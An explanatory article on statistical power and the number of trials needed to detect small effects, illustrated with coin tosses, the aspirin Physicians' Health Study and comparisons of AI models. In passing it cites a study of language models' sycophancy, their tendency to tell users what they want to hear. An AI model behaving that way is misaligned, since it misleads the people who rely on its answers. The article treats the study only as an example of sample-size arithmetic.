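# Statistical power and the number of trials needed to detect small effects, in medicine and in AI evaluation

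## What are significance, effect size and power?

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a stated size, given that the effect is real. It depends on the size of the effect, the number of observations and the strictness of the standard of evidence. Experimenters who neglect power can run a careful study, find nothing, and never learn that they had little chance of finding anything. This risk is greatest when the effect is small, and small effects can matter. A treatment that prevents a heart attack in one patient in a hundred prevents heart attacks in ten thousand of every million people who take it. The same problem arises in comparing AI models, since two models often differ by only a few percentage points on a test.

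A coin is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose somebody suspects that a coin lands heads 52% of the time instead of 50%. Or suppose an AI model answers two-choice questions, on which guessing would earn 50%, and its developers suspect that its true rate is 52%. These are the same problem. Each toss, or each question answered, is a trial: one independent attempt that yields an outcome. (In a clinical trial, somewhat confusingly, each patient is a trial in this sense.)

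The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that the coin is fair. The effect size is how large the difference is, which for this coin is 2 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.04. Statisticians also use standardised measures, which divide the difference by the natural spread of the outcomes. A single toss has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the standardised effect is 0.04. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) gives rough labels to effect sizes. For a rate compared with 50%, a difference of 5 points is small, 15 is medium and 25 is large. Cohen meant a medium effect to be "likely to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer". The 52% coin's effect is well below small, so nobody will notice it just by watching.

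### The square-root law

If you toss a fair coin 100 times, the most likely count is 50 heads, but 45 or 56 would not be unusual. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of this kind of chance variation.

If each toss scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the variance of one toss (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of heads. For a fair coin, that is 0.25. The variances of independent trials add up, so the number of heads in n tosses has a variance of 0.25n and a typical deviation of 0.5√n. Dividing by n gives the rate of heads, which has a standard error of 0.5/√n. That is 5 percentage points for 100 tosses, 1 for 2,500 and 0.5 for 10,000.

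More trials help because the signal grows faster than the noise. A 52% coin produces extra heads in proportion to n, while the scatter in the count grows only with √n. In 100 tosses it yields on average 2 more heads than a fair coin, against a scatter of 5. In 10,000 tosses it yields 200 more, against a scatter of 50. But halving the standard error of the measured proportion of heads takes four times as many tosses, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The British statistician Ronald Fisher (1925) applied the same square-root law to a count of 1,872 yeast cells under a microscope. He took the square root of the count, about 43, as its standard error, which is about 2.3% of the count.

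The coin's rate is compared with an exact 50%, but most real comparisons involve two measured rates, such as those for a drug and a placebo or for two models, and each has its own random error. The squares of the two standard errors add, so with 2,500 trials on each side the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points instead of 1.

### Two curves and a threshold

Suppose the suspect coin comes up heads in 1,300 of 2,500 tosses, or 52%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from 50%, in either direction, if the coin is fair and every other assumption behind the calculation holds. Here it is just under 5%. The condition about other assumptions is easy to overlook, but *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) emphasizes it. A small p-value may mean that the coin is biased, but it may also mean that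 the tosses were not independent, or that somebody ran many experiments and reported the most striking one.

The significance threshold, or alpha, is the false-positive rate that experimenters are willing to accept when the null hypothesis is true. They set it in advance and call a result statistically significant if its p-value is at or below it. The usual threshold is 5%. Fisher observed that on a bell curve one result in 20 lies more than 1.96 standard errors from the centre, "or nearly 2", and he called it convenient to draw the line there. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, retells a complaint by the statistician George Cobb that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and journals use it because colleges taught it.

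Fisher's test involves only the null hypothesis, but power also requires an alternative hypothesis, which Neyman and Pearson (1933) introduced in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They looked for rules of behaviour that would keep an investigator from being wrong too often in the long run, rather than for a way to learn whether any single hypothesis is true. An investigator can err by rejecting a null hypothesis that is true (a false positive, or Type I error) or by accepting one that is false (a false negative, or Type II error). The false-negative rate is called beta, and power is one minus beta.

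Plotting the scores from many thousands of repeats of the 2,500-toss experiment would show how the two errors are related. A fair coin gives a bell curve centred on 50%, with about two thirds of the scores between 49% and 51%. A 52% coin gives a curve of almost the same shape centred on 52%, and the two overlap heavily. The 5% threshold is a vertical line at 51.96%, with a second line at 48.04% for coins biased towards tails, which hardly matters here. The false-positive rate is the part of the fair coin's curve that lies outside the two lines, 5%. The false-negative rate is the part of the biased coin's curve that lies below the upper line. That line runs almost through the peak of the biased coin's curve, so close to half the curve lies below it, and power, the chance of detecting the bias, is about 52%.

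Moving the line makes one error rarer and the other more common. With the line at 52.6%, the false-positive rate drops to 1%, but power drops to 28%. At 51.6%, power rises to 64%, but the false-positive rate rises to 10%. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice to that of a court, which may convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one. Which error is worse depends on the punishment and the danger from released criminals, among other things, and they left the investigator to decide how to balance the two.

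Running more trials narrows both curves without moving their centres, so they overlap less. The table shows how this affects tests of the 52% coin at the 5% threshold.

| Tosses | Standard error (points) | Score needed for significance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 59.8% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 53.1% | 24% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 52.0% | 52% |
| 4,900 | 0.7 | 51.4% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 51.0% | 98% |

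In the same passage as his 5% line, Fisher wrote that small effects go unnoticed when there are too few data, and that lowering the standard of significance does not fix this. The top row supports his point. With 100 tosses, relaxing the threshold to 10% raises power only to about 13%, so the biased coin fails the test only slightly more often than a fair coin, which fails about 10% of the time.

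Any three of the number of trials, effect size, significance threshold and power determine the fourth, and a short formula gives the number of trials from the other three. Cohen lists 783 trials for detecting his "small" 5-point departure from 50% with 80% power. Detecting the 2-point departure takes about 4,900.

The 80% power in that calculation is also a convention, proposed by Cohen. He had found that studies in the 1960 volume of a leading psychology journal had an average power of 48% to detect medium-sized effects, and he suggested 80% as a general standard. He argued that much lower power ran too great a risk of false negatives, and that much higher power would require more subjects than most investigators could get. Together with the 5% threshold, 80% power implies that a false positive is four times as serious as a false negative. Arslan and Zenker (2024), in *Cohen's Convention,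 the Seriousness of Errors, and the Body of Knowledge*, trace the proposal to 1965 and point out that Cohen offered it for investigators with no other basis for choosing. They object that a shortage of subjects explains why researchers accept missing one real effect in five but does not justify it, and that a field that works this way will publish many results that others cannot reproduce. The objection seems fair, and the four-to-one ratio is also plainly wrong for some purposes, because somebody testing a drug or an AI model for a dangerous fault may well worry more about missing it than about a false alarm.

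A p-value concerns one candidate value for the true rate, in this case 50%. A confidence interval contains every candidate value that the same test would not reject. For 1,300 heads in 2,500 tosses, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 52%, from just above 50% to just under 54%. The 95% is the share of intervals computed this way that would contain the true rate over repeated experiments. As Greenland and colleagues stress, any one interval either contains the true rate or does not.

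### Two common misreadings

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the probability that the hypothesis is true, although many people read a p-value of 5% that way. That probability also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. In the coin example, exactly 1,300 heads is about 7.4 times as likely from a 52% coin as from a fair one. If the coin came from a bag in which half the coins are fair and half are 52% coins, the chance that it is fair is now about 12%. If nine in ten of the coins were fair, the chance is about 55%, even though the p-value is just under 5% in both cases.

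Training does little to prevent this mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret statistical results, with more than 15,000 participants. In one of those studies, researchers asked participants whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it shows how probable the hypothesis is. Only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists answered both questions correctly.

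The other misreading is to treat a non-significant result as a finding of no effect. According to *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* (2022), around half of published papers across several research fields make this mistake. Suppose the 2,500 tosses give 1,290 heads, or 51.6%. The p-value is about 11%, so the result is not significant. But 51.6% is closer to 52% than to 50%, and the confidence interval, from 49.6% to 53.6%, includes both.

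A non-significant result is stronger evidence against an effect when the test has more power. With 100 tosses, a fair coin gives a non-significant result about 95% of the time, and a coin that lands heads 52% of the time gives one about 93% of the time, so the result barely helps to distinguish them. With 10,000 tosses the figures are 95% and 2%, and a non-significant result is strong evidence against a rate of 52%. It is still weak evidence against smaller biases, because a coin that lands heads 50.3% of the time would also give a non-significant result about nine times in ten.

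*Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* (2017) argues that a non-significant p-value should never be read as support for the null hypothesis, even when power is high. Greenland and colleagues note that it is easy to build counterexamples to that reading. Suppose a coin is tossed 6,600 times, which gives 90% power against a 52% coin, and 51.1% of the tosses land heads. Tested against 50%, this result has a p-value of about 7%, which is not significant. Tested against 52%, it has a p-value of about 14%, so the data fit the biased coin better than the fair one. A non-significant result from a high-powered test is still evidence against the effect for someone who knows nothing else about the data. Someone who knows the score should use it, and here the interval from 49.9% to 52.3% includes both 50% and 52%. According to Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a p-value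 can provide evidence only against the null hypothesis, and researchers who want to show that a difference is negligible need tests designed for that purpose.

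## How many trials does a small effect need?

Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 52% of the time from a fair coin takes about 4,900 tosses at the 5% significance threshold and 80% power. If both rates have to be measured, as with a drug and a placebo, the estimated difference has twice the variance, so each group needs about 9,800 trials. That makes about 19,600 trials in total, four times as many as for the coin.

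### Deriving the formula

Suppose two groups have n trials each and true success rates p₁ and p₂. A rate measured over n trials has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and adding the two variances gives the standard error of the difference

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

The two bell curves from the coin example can also be drawn for the difference between the groups. If the null hypothesis is true, the curve is centred at zero, and the line for significance is 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true difference is 2 points, the curve is centred at 2 points. Power of 80% means that 80% of the area under this second curve lies above the line. On any bell curve, 80% of the area lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre, so the line must be 0.84 standard errors below the true difference. The true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

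Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same argument for AI evaluations. The rest is algebra. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of trials per group:

n = [z(α/2) + z(β)]² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z(α/2) is the 1.96, which depends on the significance threshold (alpha is halved because a false positive can go in either direction), and z(β) is the 0.84, which depends on the power. The square of their sum is 7.85, a multiplier set by the chosen error rates. The square brackets with p₁ and p₂ measure the noise of a single trial in each group, and the squared difference at the end is the signal.

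For 50% against 52%, the noise term is 0.2500 + 0.2496 = 0.4996 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is 7.85 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800. For 2% against 3%, the noise term is only 0.0196 + 0.0291 = 0.0487 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is about 3,800.

Halving the difference between two rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. Telling 50% from 51% takes about 39,200 trials per group. The factor is not always exactly four, because changing a rate also changes its noise. For example, telling 2% from 2.5% takes about 13,800 trials per group, 3.6 times as many as telling 2% from 3%.

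Because the number of patients needed depends on the square of the expected difference, a trial can also need many more patients when some do not get the treatment assigned to them. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes the Arterial Revascularization Trial, which compared two kinds of heart bypass surgery. Its investigators expected 25% of patients to die within ten years after one operation and 20% after the other. They calculated that they needed 2,928 patients for 90% power, and enrolled 3,102. But 16.4% of the patients assigned to the more promising operation did not get it, and 3.9% of the other group did not get theirs. If all these patients had the other operation instead, the expected difference shrinks from 5 points to 4, and power falls to about 75%. Dropouts reduce power less than switches do. If a fifth of patients drop out at random, the investigators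 need 25% more recruits, but if a fifth of each group switch to the other treatment, they need about 2.8 times as many.

A more basic difficulty is that the formula requires a guess at the effect the experiment is meant to measure. Hickey and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter to patients, which is a medical rather than a statistical judgement. As a starting point, they suggest asking investigators what results they expect or hope to see. That seems risky, since investigators tend to be optimistic. If the true effect is half the size they planned for, power drops from 80% to 29%.

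Many textbooks print a slightly longer formula, which uses the average of the two rates to set the significance threshold, because the null hypothesis assumes that the rates are equal. The two formulas give nearly the same result. For 5% against 10%, *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives 433 patients per group with the longer formula, and the shorter one gives 432.

### The price of stricter standards

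The multiplier depends only on the threshold and the power, so the same few values serve for every comparison.

| Threshold (alpha) | Power | Multiplier | Per group, 50% against 52% | Per group, 2% against 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 7.85 | 9,800 | 3,800 |
| 5% | 90% | 10.5 | 13,100 | 5,100 |
| 5% | 95% | 13.0 | 16,200 | 6,300 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 13.3 | 16,600 | 6,500 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 17.1 | 21,300 | 8,300 |

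Some researchers have proposed a 0.5% threshold for claims of new discoveries. By the table, moving from 5% to 0.5% requires 70% more trials at 80% power, but the increase can be larger in practice. Leung, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of lowering the study design significance threshold to 0.005*, applied the stricter threshold to the designs of 125 mid-stage cancer studies. The median design needed 111% more patients and 2.65 more years to recruit them. This is probably because many such studies start from a laxer threshold than 5%, and going from 10% to 0.5% multiplies the required number by 2.15.

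Even so, a stricter threshold raises the number of trials much less than a small effect does. Studies that scan the whole genome for links with a disease or trait test so many genetic variants that they use a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, a million times stricter than 5%. The tails of a bell curve thin out so fast that the multiplier is still only about 40, five times the usual value. Shrinking the effect to 45% of its size would raise the number of trials by the same factor. According to *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, recent genome-wide studies of traits such as height have used more than 100,000 people. The threshold accounts for a factor of five in that number, and most of the rest comes from each variant's small effect.

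### Working backwards from a fixed sample

Often the sample size comes first, because a benchmark has only so many questions or a hospital only so many patients. Solving the formula for the difference gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the design finds with the stated power:

minimum detectable effect = [z(α/2) + z(β)] × SE

At the usual settings this is 2.8 standard errors. For rates near 50% it comes to about 2/√n, which is 6 points with 1,000 trials per group, 2 points with 10,000 and 0.6 points with 100,000. (Two models that answer the same questions can usually do better, because the difficulty of the questions partly cancels out.)

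The term "minimum detectable effect" is slightly misleading, because a smaller effect still has some chance of being detected. A measured difference needs to be only 1.96 standard errors, or 70% of the minimum detectable effect, to be significant.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of drift in language models' stored memories, includes such a calculation. With 172 cases, the minimum detectable effect on its drift score was about 0.033, almost four times the measured change of 0.009. Detecting a true change of 0.009 would therefore take 10 to 15 times as many cases. But that multiple depends on an uncertain estimate, since the confidence interval around 0.009 runs from −0.014 to 0.033. If the true change is 0.02, three times as many cases would be enough, and if it is zero, there is no effect to detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises adding a margin for this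 kind of uncertainty in a pilot estimate.

*Effects Of Internet-Based Tailored Advice on the Use of Cholesterol-Lowering Interventions* describes a clinical trial whose investigators planned to recruit 3,938 people, for 90% power to detect a rise from 5% to 7.5% in the main outcome. (The formula gives 3,930.) They recruited 2,099, and the rate in the control group was 7.6% instead of 5%. With those figures, they could detect a difference of about 4 percentage points instead of 2.5.

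### Base rates and event counts

The higher base rate contributed to that loss of precision. The variance of a single trial, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when the rate p is 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1%. A given absolute difference is therefore hardest to detect when the rates are near 50%. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, lists 389 trials per group to distinguish 40% from 50%, but 201 to distinguish 10% from 20% or 80% from 90%.

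The same holds for AI benchmarks. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. This is true if two models each answer a separate set of 3,000 questions and both score about 50%, because the gap must then reach 2.5 points to be significant. If both score about 90%, a gap of 1.5 points is enough.

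But people who study rare outcomes usually want to know whether a treatment prevents some fraction of cases, say a fifth, rather than whether it lowers the risk by a fixed number of points, since a drug cannot lower a risk of 1% by 2 points. A low base rate makes a proportional reduction much harder to detect.

| Rate without treatment | Rate with a fifth prevented | Participants per group | Expected events, both groups |
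|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 385 | 346 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,210 | 578 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 353,000 | 635 |

From the second row to the last, the number of participants grows more than a hundredfold, while the number of events barely changes. When both rates are low, 1 − p is almost 1, and the noise term is simply p₁ + p₂. The expected number of events in the two groups together is n(p₁ + p₂), so multiplying the formula by p₁ + p₂ gives

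events = 7.85 × [(1 + r) / (1 − r)]²

where r is the ratio of the two rates. The base rate has dropped out. Detecting a treatment that halves a rare risk takes about 71 events, one that cuts it by a fifth about 640, and one that cuts it by a tenth about 2,800, however many participants it takes to produce them.

A study of 100,000 healthy people with 60 heart attacks among them is therefore less informative about a relative reduction than a study of 5,000 high-risk patients with 600. Hennekens and Buring, who ran the Physicians' Health Study of aspirin, list accumulating enough outcome events among five main issues in planning a study in *Methodologic considerations in the design and conduct of randomized trials*. They had in mind risk reductions of 10% to 30%. By the formula, a 10% reduction takes about 2,800 events to detect and a 30% reduction about 250. *Incidences of obstetric outcomes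 and sample size calculations* points out that most pregnancies in rich countries go well, which makes it hard to show that a new intervention helps. To get more events, investigators can recruit people at higher risk or follow participants for longer. They can also count several outcomes together, such as heart attacks and strokes, although the combined figure then answers a different question.

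The same arithmetic applies to rare failures of AI models. If one model fails a safety test once in 1,000 runs and its successor fails once in 2,000, detecting the improvement takes about 47,000 runs of each model. Those runs would produce about 71 failures in total.

The cholesterol study also looks better when judged by its number of events. It recruited little more than half the planned number of people, but at the higher base rate it could expect about 200 events instead of about 250. The minimum detectable effect rose from 2.5 to about 4 percentage points, but as a relative increase it hardly changed, from 50% to a little over 50%.

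### Small by which measure?

Common measures of effect size can rank the same effects in opposite orders. The most familiar are the absolute difference between two rates and the relative risk, which is their ratio. Psychologists often use the correlation between group and outcome, with each coded as 0 or 1. Cohen's h is the difference between the two rates after each rate p is transformed to 2 × arcsin(√p). The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a given value of h takes about the same number of trials to detect whatever the two rates are.

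*An Effect Size Primer* (Ferguson, 2009) discusses an extreme case, the field test of the Salk polio vaccine. Polio developed in 115 of 201,229 people in the control group and 33 of 200,745 in the vaccinated group. The table includes this case alongside some ordinary comparisons.

| Comparison | Absolute difference (points) | Ratio of rates | Cohen's h | Correlation | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
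| 50% and 52% | 2 | 1.04 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 9,800 |
| 2% and 3% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.064 | 0.032 | 3,800 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 | 1.06 | 0.19 | 0.095 | 430 |
| Polio with and without the vaccine | 0.04 | 3.5 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 35,000 |

The vaccine has by far the largest effect as a ratio but the smallest by every other measure. The number of trials needed closely follows h and the correlation. In terms of h, the sample-size formula simplifies to n = 15.7/h², which gives 392 per group for an h of 0.2, which Cohen labelled small. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, had 200 trials per group for each model, enough to detect an h of 0.28, such as a change from 50% to 64% or from 5% to 13%.

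The effect size h and the correlation show how hard an effect is to detect, but they are poor guides to how much it matters. Ferguson points out that even a perfect vaccine would have produced a correlation of only 0.017 in the polio data, because most participants were never exposed to the virus. East Carolina University's *Cohen's Conventions for Small, Medium, and Large Effects* reports that the effect of aspirin in the Physicians' Health Study was a correlation of 0.034, yet the investigators thought the effect was too large to keep giving anyone the placebo.

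Ratios have the opposite weakness, since they hide the base rate. Ferguson suggests that a doubled risk might not mean much if the base risk is 1%, though he allows lower cut-offs for outcomes such as death. That is fair for a mild rash, but for a fatal illness it would mean 10,000 extra deaths per million people. A ratio also depends on which outcome you count. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on a benchmark gives 6% more correct answers and half as many wrong ones.

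### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation assumes that measured rates follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when counts are small. *Comparative Study of Exchange Nailing and Augmentative Plating for Treating Aseptic Nonunion* describes a clinical trial of two treatments for thigh bones that had failed to heal. Its investigators assumed rates of 20% and 60% and used the formula to get 26 patients per group for 90% power, which implies about five events in one group. The statisticians Casagrande, Pike and Smith devised a correction for the exact test that researchers often use with such small counts. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Sample Size Calculator* implements this correction and lists its error as no more than 1% over fairly wide ranges. The correction raises 26 patients per group to about 35, but it adds only about 100 trials to the 9,800 needed to tell 50%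 from 52%.

For averages of measurements such as blood pressure, *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the popular rule that the bell curve is a good enough approximation from about 30 observations per group. This rule does not work for rare events, because 30 trials at a rate of 2% produce no events more than half the time. A common rule of thumb for such events is that the expected numbers of successes and failures in each group should both be at least five or ten.

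Rates near 0% or 100% also make uncertainty harder to estimate. If neither group has any failures, the estimated standard error is zero, even though the true difference is still uncertain. The Agresti–Caffo method avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group before calculating the interval. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses this method for biases that language models do not mention in their reasoning, with effects between 1.5 and 6 points. The intervals for 17 of the 52 biases included zero.

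The most serious failure comes from trials that are not independent, because a large sample does not correct it. *Time to first and recurrent missed video directly observed therapy sessions* followed 71 tuberculosis patients in Kampala who were supposed to record themselves taking their medicine. They missed 935 sessions in total, but someone who misses one session may well miss the next, so the analysis had to allow for dependence between them. Questions in an AI evaluation can be related in the same way. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence. Since the required number of trials grows with the square of the standard error, a planner who ignored the shared passages would ask for about a ninth of the questions needed.

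## Why did the aspirin trial need 22,000 physicians?

The Physicians' Health Study tested aspirin in 22,071 American physicians, all healthy men aged 40 to 84. Half took aspirin and half took a placebo. In January 1988 its investigators reported that aspirin had nearly halved the rate of heart attacks. But they had enrolled that many physicians to answer their main question, which was whether aspirin prevents deaths from cardiovascular disease, including heart disease and strokes. The study found no difference in those deaths, and by the end it had little chance of finding one.

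*Data Monitoring for the Aspirin Component of the Physicians' Health Study*, by DeMets and Hennekens, explains how this came about. DeMets sat on the board that monitored the data and Hennekens led the study, so it is an insiders' account, though a fairly frank one.

### The plan

Aspirin makes blood platelets less likely to stick together and form clots, which cause most heart attacks. In the early 1980s, the evidence for healthy people came from observational studies, which compare people who choose to take aspirin with people who don't. Some of these studies suggested a benefit of 10% to 50%. But as DeMets and Hennekens point out, the two groups may differ in other ways that affect their hearts, and the influence of those differences can be about as large as the effect being measured. Assigning aspirin at random deals with this problem because people no longer choose whether to take it.

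The investigators planned for a 20% reduction in cardiovascular deaths, with 95% power and a one-sided test at the 5% threshold. A one-sided test looks only for benefit, so the whole 5% goes on one side of the bell curve, and the line for significance is 1.64 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. With 95% power, the multiplier is 10.8 instead of the usual 7.85, and the event formula for rare outcomes gives

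deaths = 10.8 × [(1 + 0.8) / (1 − 0.8)]² ≈ 880

For the trial to record 880 cardiovascular deaths, about 4% of the 22,000 physicians had to die of cardiovascular disease during the planned 7.5 years. The investigators knew the physicians would be healthier than most people, since the trial excluded anyone with a history of cardiovascular disease. So they assumed the death rate would be 25% of the national rate in the first year, 50% in the second and 75% after that.

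The trial also used the same physicians to test whether beta-carotene, a nutrient found in carrots, prevents cancer. In this factorial design, each man was randomly assigned to aspirin or a placebo and, separately, to beta-carotene or a placebo, which made four groups. About half the men on each side of the aspirin comparison were taking beta-carotene, so any effect it had on their hearts should cancel out, and the comparison could use all 22,071 men. Two separate studies of the same size would have needed about 44,000. The design works only if neither pill alters the effect of the other, and the investigators knew of no reason why either would.

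The investigators wrote to more than 261,000 physicians, of whom about 33,000 were eligible and willing to take part. *Estimating the effect of the run-in* (Lang, Buring and colleagues, 1991) describes an 18-week run-in before randomisation, during which every man received active aspirin and a beta-carotene placebo. The investigators then randomised only the 22,071 who were still eligible and willing and had taken at least two thirds of their pills.

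Discarding a third of a willing sample can increase power, because men who do not take their pills dilute the difference between the groups, and the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. A 23% rise in pill-taking is therefore enough to make up for losing 34% of the sample. The delay also reduced the expected number of events by about 7%, which raises the break-even point to about 27%. Lang and colleagues estimated the actual rise at between 20% and 41%, and concluded that the run-in usually increased power and at worst reduced it negligibly. The run-in also saved the expense of following 11,152 men. It may also have removed some men who tolerated aspirin badly, which could be one reason why bleeding was less common in the study than in earlier clinical trials of aspirin.

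### Too few deaths

An independent board was due to review the results every six months. It had expected 733 cardiovascular deaths by its December 1987 meeting, about five years into the study, but only 88 had been confirmed, 44 in each group.

That count was incomplete, because reviewers had not yet checked about a third of the reported events. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *US Physicians Health Study*, gives final death rates of 0.73% with aspirin and 0.75% with placebo, or about 164 deaths in total, still less than a quarter of the expected number. Doctors who have no heart disease, volunteer for a prevention study and take their pills for 18 weeks are evidently much healthier than even a cautious planner would assume.

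The board recalculated the study's power to detect a 20% reduction in deaths and found it was about 50%. The study would have had 90% power only if aspirin prevented at least 35% of the deaths.

The 50% figure was itself too high, because it ignored the results so far. The board therefore also calculated the conditional power, which is the chance of reaching significance by the planned end of the trial, given the data so far. The confirmed deaths were split evenly between the two groups, so later deaths would have to be split very unevenly for the overall difference to be significant. If aspirin prevented 20% of deaths from then on, the chance of a significant result was 32%. For that chance to reach 80%, aspirin would have had to prevent 40% of them.

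Recruitment had ended five years earlier, so the trial could not gain power by enrolling more physicians. At the observed death rate, it would have needed about 220,000 physicians to record 880 deaths in five years. The board calculated that the existing participants would need a total of 20.5 years of follow-up. More than 85% of the men who survived a heart attack had since received a prescription for aspirin, so many of the men in the placebo group at greatest risk of dying were now taking the drug, which made the two groups more alike.

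### The heart attacks

Heart attacks were a secondary outcome, which the investigators had named in advance but had not used to set the sample size. The table shows the heart attacks and the deaths for each of the board's last three formal meetings.

| Meeting | Heart attacks, aspirin | Heart attacks, placebo | Difference in standard errors | Cardiovascular deaths, aspirin | Cardiovascular deaths, placebo |
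|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1986 | 75 | 122 | 3.4 | 28 | 33 |
| January 1987 | 89 | 154 | 4.2 | 37 | 42 |
| December 1987 | 104 | 189 | 5.0 | 44 | 44 |

The board's guideline for stopping early required a difference of at least three standard errors, much stricter than the usual 1.96, because the board looked at the data repeatedly. The difference in heart attacks passed that threshold in mid-1986, but the study continued for about another year and a half. Under the board's policy, heart attacks alone would not justify stopping, and the participants had joined on the understanding that deaths were the main outcome.

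By December 1987, running the trial for three more years would have revealed little more about aspirin's effect on deaths, and the men on placebo would have gone that time without knowing that the aspirin group was having fewer heart attacks. If told, many would have started taking aspirin, which would have weakened the comparison. The board unanimously recommended stopping, and six of the seven experts who reviewed the results for the *New England Journal of Medicine* agreed. Within three years of the announcement, 89% of the placebo group had chosen to take aspirin, so nobody could have resumed the comparison.

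The final report, based on a complete check of the reported events, put the relative risk of a heart attack at 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.70. The relative risk of cardiovascular death was 0.96, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.54. That interval includes the 20% reduction the trial was designed to detect, no effect, and a 50% increase.

Aspirin prevented many heart attacks but did not reduce deaths. The board's figures imply that by December 1987 there had been 5 fatal heart attacks with aspirin and 18 with placebo, but 39 cardiovascular deaths from other causes with aspirin and 26 with placebo. A split as uneven as 39 to 26 happens by chance more than one time in ten, so aspirin may not have caused the difference in these other deaths.

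The results for strokes were worrying but inconclusive, because a sample large enough to settle the question of heart attacks was far too small for strokes. Aspirin reduces clotting, so it might prevent strokes caused by clots and cause more strokes from bleeding in the brain. By December 1987 the aspirin group had had 10 moderate, severe or fatal bleeding strokes, against 2 in the placebo group. In the final report, the relative risk for all bleeding strokes was 2.14, with an interval from 0.96 to 4.77. Guirguis-Blake, Evans and colleagues (2016), in *Aspirin for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Events*, list 110 non-fatal strokes of all kinds with aspirin and 92 with placebo. By the event formula, detecting a 20% increase with 80% power at the usual two-sided threshold takes about 950 strokes, and the study had 202.

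### How small was the effect?

By December 1987, 0.94% of the aspirin group and 1.71% of the placebo group had had a heart attack. The difference is 0.77 percentage points, or one heart attack prevented for every 130 men who took aspirin for about five years. The aspirin group had 45% fewer heart attacks than the placebo group, and the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was 0.034.

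The psychologist Robert Rosenthal used that last number to argue that researchers misjudge small effects. They often square a correlation and read the result as the share of variation in the outcome that the treatment explains. Rosenthal (1990) offered a series of guesses for aspirin, from 0.90 down to 0.20, before giving the answer, 0.0011, or about a tenth of one percent of the variation in who had a heart attack. He added that such results are not at all unusual in biomedical research. The article also reported a correlation of 0.32 for the benefits of psychotherapy, far larger than the correlation for aspirin.

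Squaring a correlation is a poor way to judge importance even in simple cases. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) describes a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the winnings is twice as high, 0.89 against 0.45. The squared correlations attribute 80% of the variation in winnings to the dime and 20% to the nickel, as if the dime mattered four times as much.

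Rosenthal's alternative was the binomial effect size display, a table he had devised with the statistician Donald Rubin. It turns a correlation into two success rates by adding half of it to 50% and subtracting half of it from 50%. For aspirin, the display shows heart attacks in 48.3% of the men who took it and 51.7% of those who did not. Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, found the display useful with a lay audience, who struggled with standardised effect sizes but understood percentages at once.

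These percentages are hypothetical. They show what the same correlation would look like if half of all the men had had a heart attack. Randolph and Edmondson report that one critic, McGraw, called the display "terribly misleading", partly because readers may take the figures for actual rates. Thompson and Schumacker objected in 1997 that it "dramatically distorts effect sizes" when success rates are not close to 50%. In the aspirin study, almost 99% of the men had no heart attack, so the display exaggerates the absolute difference more than fourfold, from 0.77 percentage points to 3.4, and shrinks the relative reduction from 45% to 7%.

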